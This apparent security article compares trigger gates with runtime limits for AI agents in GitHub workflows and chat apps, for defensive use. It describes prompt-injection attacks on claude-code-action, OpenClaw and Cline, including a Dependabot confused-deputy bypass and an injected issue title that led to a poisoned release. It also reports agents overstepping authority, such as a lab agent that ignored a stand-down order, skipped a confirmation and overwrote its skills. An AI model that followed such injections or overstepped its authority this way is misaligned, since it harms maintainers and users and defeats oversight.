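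| A trusted intermediary | An outsider gets an approved bot to act | Checking who originally caused the event |
| A change after the check | Someone alters the material after a person has approved the run | Tying the approval to fixed content |
| An error in the list | The software misreads who is on the allowlist | Keeping lists separate, and refusing everyone when a list is missing |
| A deliberate wildcard | A maintainer admits everyone | Removing the wildcard, or limiting what the agent can do |

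### Trust in a name

Software can act on GitHub through a GitHub App, which has its own account with a name ending in "[bot]". Until January 2026, claude-code-action let any account with such a name skip the check for write access. Administrators choose which Apps to install on their repositories, but this didn't keep outsiders' Apps from skipping the check. Anyone can register an App, and an App can open an issue on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it.

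*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an outsider could exploit this. In claude-code-action's tag mode, where a user starts the agent by mentioning Claude, a second check verified through GitHub that the account belonged to a person. Agent mode, where the workflow file supplies the task, had no second check, so an outsider's App could start the agent on an issue containing a prompt injection. The injection could lead the agent to reveal credentials that gave write access to the project's code. Anthropic used a similar workflow in claude-code-action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the component and reached the projects that depend on it.

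RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported the bypass on January 12. Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the second check to agent mode. It rated this flaw and several related ones 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, and paid $4,800 for the reports. The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had attacked a live target through Anthropic's own repository. Attackers did exploit related setups in which a maintainer had loosened the gate.

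The fix also stopped some legitimate runs. Code reviews broke at a project that tests changes to the Linux kernel, according to a message linked from Anthropic's fix. The project's maintainers had never added their bot to the list of allowed bots, and hadn't noticed because the flaw let it trigger runs anyway.

Wiz found a similar mistake in the settings for admitting bots. Maintainers who used claude-code-action or codex-action could choose to allow all bots, perhaps thinking of the few that worked on their project. The code then admitted every App on GitHub, including any an attacker had just created. In claude-code-action, listing a single bot by name could also fail, because an attacker could register the name if nobody had taken it or its owner had given it up.

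OpenAI responded by adding a setting where maintainers list custom bots one at a time, and its *Security* page says the setting doesn't accept a wildcard. Anthropic kept its wildcard and added a warning that the component doesn't check whether allowed bots have write access. OpenAI's change is safer because it doesn't depend on maintainers reading the documentation.

Checking a permanent account number, like the numeric IDs that OpenClaw uses for Telegram, stops someone from getting through the gate by taking over a trusted name. The gate must also look up what that account may do in the repository, since the number only identifies the bot. Chat gates can also fail by trusting names. OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (July 2026) both describe flaws in which OpenClaw's connection to Matrix, a chat network, matched senders by display name.

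### A trusted intermediary

Checking an account's permanent number doesn't help if the account is genuine but someone else caused it to act. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating the outside packages a project uses, is a common example. Its pull requests are routine, so maintainers often let it past their gates. Wiz found several popular projects that allowed Dependabot to trigger claude-code-action.

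These gates usually check a value that GitHub calls the actor. zizmor, a tool that scans workflow files for security mistakes, warns that the actor is the last account to act on a pull request, which may not be the account that opened it. An outsider can prepare a pull request and then get Dependabot to act on it. Because Dependabot is on the allowlist, the gate starts a run on the outsider's material. When Wiz tried this against claude-code-action, it rejected a run under the outsider's own account but accepted the next one, with Dependabot as the actor.

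This is the confused deputy problem again: a stranger gets past the gate by using Dependabot, which is on the allowlist. The technique isn't specific to agents. Boost Security's *Weaponizing Dependabot* credits the researcher Hugo Vincent with discovering it and reports that attackers used it in December 2024 against Kong Ingress Controller, a program that directs network traffic. Lupin & Holmes' *First Week, First Hack* (2026) describes an exploitable workflow with the same check in a package with 40 million weekly downloads.

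Write the accounts that led to a run, in order, as a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and the allowlist as A. These gates check only that

aₙ ∈ A.

In the Dependabot case, a₁ is the outsider and a₂ is Dependabot, so the check passes. A gate that also required a₁ ∈ A would stop the run. For pull requests, zizmor recommends checking the account that opened the request, which GitHub records separately.

OpenAI has removed Dependabot from the bots that codex-action trusts. But many projects have written the weak check into their own workflow files, and an update to a component doesn't change those files. Maintainers have to find and replace each copy of the check.

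The same problem can arise when one agent starts another. Suppose a release agent accepts calls only from the project's issue-sorting agent. If a stranger writes an issue that persuades the sorting agent to call the release agent, the release agent's gate allows the call because it comes from an approved caller. To refuse the call, the gate would need a record of who wrote the issue that prompted it, stored where the sorting agent can't alter it.

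### A change after the check

Even an approval from the right person can fail if the material changes before the agent reads it. Suppose a maintainer reads a stranger's bug report, finds nothing wrong and adds the "agent-fix" label. The stranger can still edit the report, and if they do so before the agent fetches it, the model receives text the maintainer never approved.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Split-Second Side Doors* (Proulx, 2025) describes it in helper bots that copy proposed code from an outsider's fork into a project's own repository. If the outsider changed the code after the check but before the bot copied it, the bot could bring malicious code into the project.

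RyotaK found a version of this error in claude-code-action. Someone who could edit issues but couldn't start the agent could wait for a maintainer's issue to start a run, then change the issue before the model read it. Anthropic responded by making claude-code-action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger.

In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt reported a way around this protection. As Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, explains, the component makes two decisions when a maintainer starts a run by adding a label. It checks that the maintainer has write access, and it sets a cutoff time T. A comment written or last edited at time t should reach the model only if

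t ≤ T.

The component took the maintainer's identity from the event that started the run, but it worked out T from the issue's later history without checking that the event it found there was the maintainer's. A collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can manage labels and comment but can't change code, could cause a later event that the component would mistake for the original.

In Jha's example, the maintainer starts the run at 10:01 and the collaborator comments at 10:02. The comment should be too late, but the collaborator's next action moves T to 10:03, so the comment is included. The collaborator still can't start the agent directly, but they can add text to a run that the maintainer has already authorized and that has the maintainer's permission to change code.

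CodeAnt tested this with a harmless-looking task on local copies of the software. The maintainer's instructions told Claude to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file and push the file to the repository. The late comment supplied a value but contained no instructions. Claude copied and pushed the collaborator's value whenever the cutoff moved, and didn't create the file when the cutoff stayed in place.

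Even a model that resisted every prompt injection could have made the same mistake, because the maintainer had asked it to copy the value. This makes the flaw more troubling than its narrow conditions suggest. An attacker needs the triage role, a workflow that starts on labels, a task that uses the late text, and good timing. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 and had not confirmed a fixed version by August 24.

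Jha recommends carrying the original event's identity and time through the run, and stopping the run if the software can't tell which event authorized it. Checking that the same person caused both events would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because that person may have added the same label twice. Until there is a fix, Jha advises projects to let only people with write access apply the label and to review the agent's changes before other automation uses them.

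The safest design for an approval gate is to save exactly what the approver saw and give the agent that copy. This is easy for code because every version in a repository has its own identifier. For issues and comments, the software has to save the text itself. But the agent will miss corrections made after the approval, so the maintainer may have to approve a second run.

### Errors in the list

In some versions of OpenClaw, a colleague whom the owner had approved for direct messages could also start the agent in a group, which that approval shouldn't have allowed. GCVE's *GHSA-JV6R-27WW-4GW4* (2026), an advisory that OpenClaw published on March 3, traces the problem to code that included direct-message approvals from pairing in the list it used to check group senders. Version 2026.2.26 fixed it.

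The error affected several apps that OpenClaw connects to, and its severity ratings vary widely. OSV's *GHSA-wm8r-w8pf-2v6w* (2026) rates the Signal version 3.7 out of 10, while PT Security's *PT-2026-27024 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) rates the LINE version 7.1. For BlueBubbles, which connects OpenClaw to iMessage, GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) describes the problem as a limited inconsistency that doesn't give anyone control of the computer. The lower ratings seem right for most personal agents, since the colleague could already give the agent instructions in private. A higher rating makes sense if the owner gave the agent more powerful tools in the group.

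An empty list caused a more basic failure in OpenClaw's plugin for Synology Chat, a workplace messaging app. The plugin's default policy was to admit only accounts on the allowlist. If the owner hadn't added any accounts, the plugin admitted everyone. With L as the allowlist and s as the sender, a gate should start the agent only if

s ∈ L,

but the plugin started it if

L = ∅ or s ∈ L.

Programmers often treat an empty filter as no filter. A shop's website, for example, shows every product when the customer hasn't ticked any boxes, as the customer expects. An empty allowlist should instead block everyone, because the owner hasn't approved anyone.

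The flaw was in two OpenClaw releases, and version 2026.2.24 fixed it by rejecting every sender when the list is empty, according to GCVE's *GHSA-GW85-XP4Q-5GP9* (2026). That advisory rated the flaw medium, partly because an attacker had to be able to send messages through the owner's Synology system. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.22 < 2026.2.24* rates it high, at 8.3.

Rejecting everyone when a setting is missing also helps the owner notice the mistake, because the agent doesn't answer their first message. If the gate admits everyone instead, the agent answers the owner as usual and nothing seems wrong. Anyone setting up a gate should therefore test it from an account it ought to refuse.

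### A deliberate wildcard

Sometimes the gate works, but a maintainer has set it to admit everyone. Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues did this by putting an asterisk in the setting that lists users who may start claude-code-action without write access. A comment in the file said this was necessary if people without write access create issues. They usually do on a public project, and RyotaK says many repositories copied the example.

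Anthropic already advised giving such a workflow only narrow permissions, such as labeling issues, but RyotaK showed that a stranger could still do much more than mislabel an issue. On GitHub, permission to label issues also allows editing other people's issues. The component published a public summary of each run, and a misled agent could include its access token there.

In RyotaK's scenario, a stranger obtains the token this way and uses it to edit an issue that a maintainer has just written for a second agent. The second agent's gate admits only people with write access, and it correctly identifies the maintainer. But the agent then reads the stranger's edited text, and it can change the project's code. Because strangers can trigger the weaker agent, the stronger agent's gate provides much less protection. A maintainer who checks each workflow separately could easily miss this.

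After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, blocked the edits described earlier and removed secrets from the programs that Claude Code starts. These patches close particular ways to exploit an open trigger, but anyone can still start the agent if the maintainer keeps the asterisk. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and recommends against using the asterisk even with narrow permissions.

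Attackers exploited a similar setting at Cline, which makes a coding agent, in February 2026. Wildcards are at least easy to find because they appear in the workflow file. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* describes an automated check for them and recommends having the agent respond only to maintainers' commands. If a project needs to let strangers start the agent, the maintainer has to rely on runtime limits. Anthropic's *Security* page, for example, describes a cap on how many times the agent can use a particular script per run, such as two label changes.

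### Stolen accounts and insiders

Most of these failures come from mistakes that developers or maintainers can fix. A gate without those mistakes would still admit someone using a stolen approved account, because the account number, the permissions and the original cause of the event would all be correct.

The risk grows with the length of the allowlist. Suppose that each approved account has probability p of being stolen in a year and that thefts are independent. With n accounts, the probability that a thief gets at least one is

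1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 5% for a list of five maintainers and about 87% for a list of 200 people with write access. The 1% is only an illustration, and real thefts aren't independent, since one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues. But the comparison shows why write access can be a poor test of who should start an agent on a large project. Better login security and a shorter list both reduce the risk.

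An insider can pass a trigger gate without stealing credentials. In the XZ compromise, discovered in March 2024, a contributor helped maintain a widely used compression library for more than two years before hiding a backdoor in it. A role gate would have admitted that person because the project had given them the role. OpenClaw explicitly treats authenticated operators as trusted in its security model, so misuse by one of them isn't a flaw in its gate under that model.

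Requiring a second person's approval would make it harder for an insider to misuse the agent, as long as that person reads the request and the software prevents changes to it after approval. Every ordinary run would also have to wait for approval. That delay may be worthwhile for an agent that publishes releases, but few teams would accept it for one that answers questions.

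## What can limits on a running agent do that a gate cannot?

Someone who steals an approved account can get through a trigger gate that is working correctly, and the gate does nothing once the run has started. A runtime limit still applies, because it restricts the agent no matter who started it. If the agent can send email only to colleagues, the thief can't use it to email files outside the company. The same limit applies when the owner starts the agent and it reads a stranger's instructions in a document, or when the agent makes a mistake that nobody prompted.

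GitHub and Cloudflare, a company that sells network and security services, have each described a design that relies mainly on runtime limits.

### An agent that can only propose changes

In an ordinary GitHub Actions run, every program can reach the same secrets and connect to any site. That suits fixed scripts but is dangerous for an agent, whose behavior depends on what it reads. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent will misuse whatever it can reach. The misuse listed in GitHub's *Under the hood* includes reading and changing things the agent shouldn't and abusing the channels it is supposed to use.

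Suppose a maintainer has turned off the filter on outsiders' text and asks the agent to investigate a stranger's bug report. The report contains hidden instructions to find the project's credentials, send them to an outside server, and add a malicious line to the code. The maintainer has the required role, so the role check lets the run start.

The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment without the key for the paid model or the credentials for the agent's tools. Separate programs hold these and pass the agent's requests along. A firewall limits the agent's internet traffic to listed sites. Even if the agent follows the hidden text, it shouldn't find the key or credentials, and it can't connect to the attacker's server.

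The agent also can't change the repository. To post a comment or propose new code, it saves a request. After the agent finishes, other software checks the request against rules the workflow's author set. These rules can allow only certain kinds of change, cap the number of pull requests (at three, for example), and remove web addresses from the text. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, another AI agent, which has no write access, also looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops. Otherwise, a separate job with write access makes the changes.

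The malicious line could therefore reach a pull request only if the checking agent missed it, and even then a maintainer would normally have to merge it. An agent with write access could have put the line directly into the code.

A cap on pull requests holds however persuasive the attacker's text is. The checking agent is less dependable because it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, so the same trick might work on both. Maintainers can add ordinary security scanners to the checking step.

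Isolation also makes an agent less useful. Coding agents need compilers and other programs, and many of them break in a bare container. GitHub therefore lets the agent use programs from the host machine while hiding some files and making most others read-only. It describes this as a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility".

### Permissions that shrink during a task

*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, Cloudflare, August 2026) presents a more general design. It compares trusting a run because of who started it with the older mistake of trusting requests from inside a company's own network, which meant that an intruder who got onto the network was trusted too. Google's BeyondCorp project replaced this with checks on the user and the device for each request.

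Silverlock's rule for agents is "Do not trust the run." Permission to start a task, or to take one action in it, doesn't carry over to the next action. An agent that starts legitimately may later read text that misleads it. It can also copy a database table and send it outside the company before monitoring designed for people reacts. The argument is persuasive because a gate acts before the agent has read anything, and much of the danger comes from what the agent reads later.

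In Cloudflare's design, software sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions when a task begins. Write T for the permissions in an approved template for that kind of task, U for those of the person or system that started it, and A for those of the agent service. The ceiling is

C₀ = T ∩ U ∩ A,

which the rules of whoever owns the data can narrow further. Including U deals with the employee who asked an agent for everyone's salaries, because the agent can't open anything that the employee can't.

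The agent receives a credential that expires when the task ends. The credential works only with a key that the model never sees, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it. Software checks every action against the agent's current permissions, which can shrink during the task but never grow:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet and illustrates it with an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. A timer starts the agent, which fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent can also open a support case with the processor. When the report arrives, the software removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk, waits for every part of the system to confirm the change, and only then passes the report to the model.

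One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the software refuses because the agent no longer has the permission to open support cases that it had when the task began. The agent can still post its summary, but only in a fixed form containing a status and totals, with no room for the account history.

A trigger gate couldn't have helped, because the company's own timer started the run. A similar ratchet might have stopped EchoLeak by blocking Copilot from sending data outside the company once it had read private data, as long as the block covered the image that the employee's app loaded.

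The ratchet also blocks useful actions. If the agent found a real error in the processor's report, it couldn't open a support case without a newly authorized task. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, or along a route the software doesn't control. The design is a reference architecture, and Silverlock gives no test results for it.

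Agents that serve several people, like the one the housemates shared, remain a harder problem. A company could give each person a separate agent, or give a shared agent only the permissions that all its users have, but either choice makes the agent less useful to the team. Silverlock isn't confident that anyone can yet build a complete solution.

### Asking a person about every action

Another runtime limit makes the agent ask a person before each risky action. It can stop an action that hostile text prompted, because the person judges the action rather than who started the run. But Silverlock warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see a stream of mostly harmless requests start approving them without reading. Windows had this problem with User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users learned to click through it.

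Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

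Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful when a bad command could delete their own code. But the lower stakes wouldn't easily explain why the testers became less careful as a session went on.

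Users seem to examine larger decisions more closely. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections are probably about a plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people are reading the plans.

Many users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, shows the script's name but not the commands inside it.

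Even a careful reviewer can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose an agent asks to copy customer records into a project folder, and an hour later asks to share the folder with a contractor. Each request may look routine by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer what the next action would accomplish combined with earlier ones. In a small test, reviewers shown this combined effect approved fewer unsafe actions than reviewers given the same evidence as a log, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

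Silverlock would reserve human approval for creating or changing a task's template and for a few high-risk actions. Software would allow or refuse everything else. The testers rarely caught dangerous commands, so this seems a better use of people's attention than asking them to approve every step.

### Hostile text in an authorized run

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that better models may not eliminate prompt injection. If they are right, runtime limits matter more.

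Suppose an agent that handles travel refunds reads an email saying that the department head has approved a claim. In one case the department head really did approve it. In another, the sender is lying. If the agent has no way to check, it sees the same evidence in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, a. Its chance of refusing the genuine claim is 1 − a, and its chance of paying the false one is a. These add up to

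(1 − a) + a = 1,

so an agent that makes one error less often must make the other more often. A more capable model can't escape this, because the two cases give it nothing to tell them apart.

The agent could tell the two cases apart by checking the claim against the company's approval records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that every agent will face two cases it can't tell apart, since that depends on what the agent can verify. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision. Their argument is therefore a reason to give agents reliable ways to check claims, and to limit the damage when agents can't check them.

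Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how easily false claims of permission mislead an agent. They gave an email assistant a tool for sending messages, but the user's instructions covered only reading tasks, such as summarizing the inbox. An attacking model wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a message anyway. After each failure, the attacking model received feedback and revised the email, for up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts.

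The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message in which the user gave permission. The assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had recognized an unrefined email as an injection, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's instruction. The best emails also worked without changes on other models, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

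An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email it shouldn't have, which might not cause serious harm. The models are also no longer the newest. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when Claude Code's automated check was on. But the attackers had refined those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer models. Unrefined emails had barely worked on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's assistant either, so the July result doesn't show how the newer models would fare against an attacker who keeps trying.

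A trigger gate would not have stopped any of the attacks on the email assistant, because the user started every run. Withholding the sending tool would have stopped them all without affecting the user's request, which didn't involve sending anything. Limiting the agent is harder when the user wants it to reply to some emails, because the software must then decide which replies to allow, perhaps by restricting the recipients.

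### Harm with no attacker

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody is trying to mislead it. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's email contained two requests. One was for an internal job that the user had authorized, such as updating a tracker. The other was for a message to an outsider that the user hadn't approved, such as confirming a commitment to a supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped sending them, but GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of cases. Software could apply the same rule to every run by holding any email to an outsider until the user approves it.

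*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem across a wider range of work. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which agents did something their users hadn't authorized, then expanded them into 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

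The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol setup to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 setup, and higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. An owner couldn't detect unauthorized actions by checking whether the agent finished its work, because 19.1% of the completed runs included one.

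The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks in which one version contained a malicious injection and the other contained ordinary pressure, which might come from the user's instructions or from events during the run. Agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. Protecting an agent only from attackers would therefore miss many of the cases in which it exceeds its authorization.

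These rates don't predict how often an agent will overstep in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and deliberately left the unauthorized actions possible. Many of those actions, such as reacting to the user's own pull request without permission, did no direct harm.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may have helped, but more careful agents might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorized proposal, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

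*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real case in a university research lab. The lab's main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could execute commands without restriction from the agent software. When it recommended installing a developer tool, a second agent that reviewed its work objected. The lab's principal investigator agreed, and the second agent told the main agent to stand down. The main agent acknowledged the message.

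Six hours later the investigator forwarded a social-media thread about the tool for discussion and asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The investigator replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent said it would install the tool "with your approval" and began without waiting for an answer.

The installer paused for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips that step. This installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine, tried to set up access to an account, and tried a command that required administrator rights. The operating system refused that command. The investigator then noticed and told the agent to stop, about twelve minutes after asking for its insights.

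The reviewing agent found and removed one package the next day, but the lab didn't discover the rest of the damage until a fuller investigation days later. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the investigator was allowed to use it, so a correct trigger gate would have let every message through. The operating system's refusal was the only control that worked. A software-enforced rule against installing anything without separate approval would have stopped the agent at the start. The stand-down message failed because the agent could ignore it.

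A single case can't show how common such failures are or whether the thread caused this one. The agent was already inclined to install the tool before it saw the thread, and it had written instructions both to ask when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the thread made the second instruction more influential, but they don't claim to have shown this. The evidence is also limited because one of the researchers built the system and took part in the incident.

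Anthropic describes similar behavior inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and delete others, which would have destroyed training work in progress. The automated check blocked both actions. Such a check can block an action whether an attacker, a vague instruction or the model's own mistake led to it.

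### Where limits fall short

In some tests, narrow permissions have greatly reduced the number of successful attacks. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) used the kind of capabilities that Hardy proposed for the compiler. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core software that controls what other programs can reach. The paper tested an agent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. When the agent could call every function, 46% to 49% of the attacks succeeded. When it could call only the functions its task needed, 6% to 7% succeeded. The attacks that still succeeded presumably needed only those functions. The model, GPT-4o mini, is old and fairly easy to mislead, so the improvement came from the limit rather than the model's resistance.

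*AGENTCAP* (2026), which also gives an agent capabilities for one task at a time, reduced successful attacks in every setting tested. With GPT-5.4, it reduced them to zero in two sets of tasks.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested two permission controls on agents that work through a command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks from either. One of the controls also reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The controls may have done poorly because a command line can do almost anything, which makes it hard to remove only the dangerous part. This is easier when an agent has one function for reading a calendar and another for sending email, since the second can be removed on its own. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own versions of the two controls.

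A limit can also miss one of the agent's tools. In June 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of Anthropic's agent for GitHub workflows. When outsiders could start the agent, Anthropic ran its commands in a sandbox and hid credentials from them. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. Microsoft showed that a planted instruction could lead the agent to read the model key with that tool and reveal it. Anthropic had fixed the flaw in May, about a week after Microsoft reported it.

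A maintainer who knew about the sandbox could reasonably have thought the key was safe. To check, they would have had to find out what each tool could reach, including read-only tools that seem harmless. GitHub's design avoids this problem by keeping the model key out of the agent's container, and Microsoft recommends that design.

Microsoft also recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which forbids the combination that Willison blamed for EchoLeak. The rule treats an agent's ability to change things as seriously as its ability to send data out. A gate can help remove untrusted input, but only if the agent doesn't fetch strangers' text later in the run.

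GitHub's design also depends on how maintainers configure it. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Noma set up a workflow that could read an organization's private repositories and post public comments. An outsider's issue then led the agent to publish a file from a private repository. The agent didn't need to escape its container or steal a credential, because the workflow's author had allowed both the reading and the posting.

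### Comparing the two controls

A simple calculation shows when a gate or a limit is likely to do more. Count the runs that outsiders and insiders start in some period, and suppose that every harmful run causes the same loss, L. The expected loss is

L × [Nₒ·h·p + Nᵢ·(q + m)].

Outsiders start Nₒ runs. A share h of these are hostile, and each hostile start succeeds with probability p. Insiders start Nᵢ runs, and each has a probability q of harm from text the agent reads and a probability m of harm with no attacker.

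In an invented example, outsiders start 1,000 runs, 1% of them are hostile, and 10% of the hostile runs succeed, so outsiders cause 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 harmful run on average. Insiders start 500 runs, with q = 0.0004 and m = 0.0001, so they add 500 × 0.0005 = 0.25. The total is 1.25L.

| Control | Loss from outsiders' runs | Loss from insiders' runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 0.25L | 1.25L |
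| A gate that stops all outsiders | 0 | 0.25L | 0.25L |
| A limit that cuts the loss per harmful run tenfold | 0.1L | 0.025L | 0.125L |
| Both | 0 | 0.025L | 0.025L |

The gate removes the larger source of loss, but the limit does better because it reduces both. With these values, a limit has to cut L more than fivefold to beat the gate. In general, it has to cut L by a factor greater than

1 + Nₒ·h·p / [Nᵢ·(q + m)].

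Whether the gate or the limit works better depends on the deployment. If 10% of outsiders' runs were hostile, the loss without any control would be 10.25L. The gate would still leave 0.25L and the tenfold limit 1.025L, so the gate would be the better choice. For a private agent that outsiders can't reach, Nₒ is already zero, so a gate adds nothing.

The model assumes that the gate never fails, but real gates admit stolen accounts and sometimes accept triggers from the wrong bot. It also treats every harmful run as equally damaging, although an attacker may look for the most damaging action available and an accident may be minor. It ignores that a limit can reduce p, q and m as well as L, since an agent that can't send email can't leak anything by email. Finally, an average hides rare disasters, which may matter more to a company than many small losses.

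It also counts only harm. It leaves out the harmless runs that the gate blocks, which with these values are 990 of the outsiders' 1,000, and the useful work that a tight limit prevents.

An attacker who can no longer start the agent may instead plant instructions where the agent will read them during an insider's run, which would raise q. If q rose from 0.0004 to 0.0024, an average of one more of the insiders' runs would be harmful, cancelling the gate's benefit.

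## Would a gate or a limit have stopped two real incidents?

Early in 2026, an outsider published an unauthorized release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, apparently after opening a GitHub issue that misled the project's own agent. A gate on who could trigger that agent would probably have stopped the attack. That same winter, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people. X tried a gate on Grok, but some of the users it admitted kept making the images.

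### From an issue title to a bad release

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort and answer new issues. They built it with claude-code-action, used the asterisk setting to let anyone start it, and gave it a tool for running commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow also put each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt.

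The maintainers had set some limits. The agent's GitHub token could edit issues but not code, and the only secret in the run was the key for the model. Khan found a way around these limits that needed just one issue:

1. An outsider opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package before doing anything else. The package seems to belong to Cline but comes from the outsider's own copy of the repository.
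2. The agent runs the installation command. The package includes a script that starts during installation, so the outsider's code is now running on the workflow's machine.
3. That code floods the project's cache, a store of files that workflows keep so they don't have to download them again. Any workflow in the repository can write to it. Once the cache passes 10 GB, GitHub deletes the least recently used files, and the outsider's code puts tampered ones in their place.
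4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, a timer starts the workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test version. It loads the tampered files, which run with access to the publishing tokens.
5. The outsider uses a stolen token to publish a release. Tokens for the nightly version also work for the main one.

Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran the command every time. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted attacks best in the contest that OpenClaw cites. But installing a package is an ordinary request for a coding agent, so a maintainer who chose the model for that result would have had little protection here.

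Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and followed up three times without a substantive answer, then published it on February 9. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the maintainers removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials. The next day someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working tokens for two of the registries where Cline publishes its software. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all its publishing tokens.

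The maintainers had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0.

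The official advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity low and notes that OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith, whose company sells protection against such attacks, considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without asking because it can run commands and read files. The low rating describes what this release did, but the same token could have delivered malware to the same users.

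### The attacker's probable route

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the title of a deleted issue that was opened in Cline's repository on January 28. The account that opened it was called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first i. The title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package, and Bargury concludes that the attacker copied the wording from a test repository that Khan had left public. If the attack began with this issue, it came 27 days after Khan's report and 12 days before Khan's article, so a quick response to the report would have prevented it.

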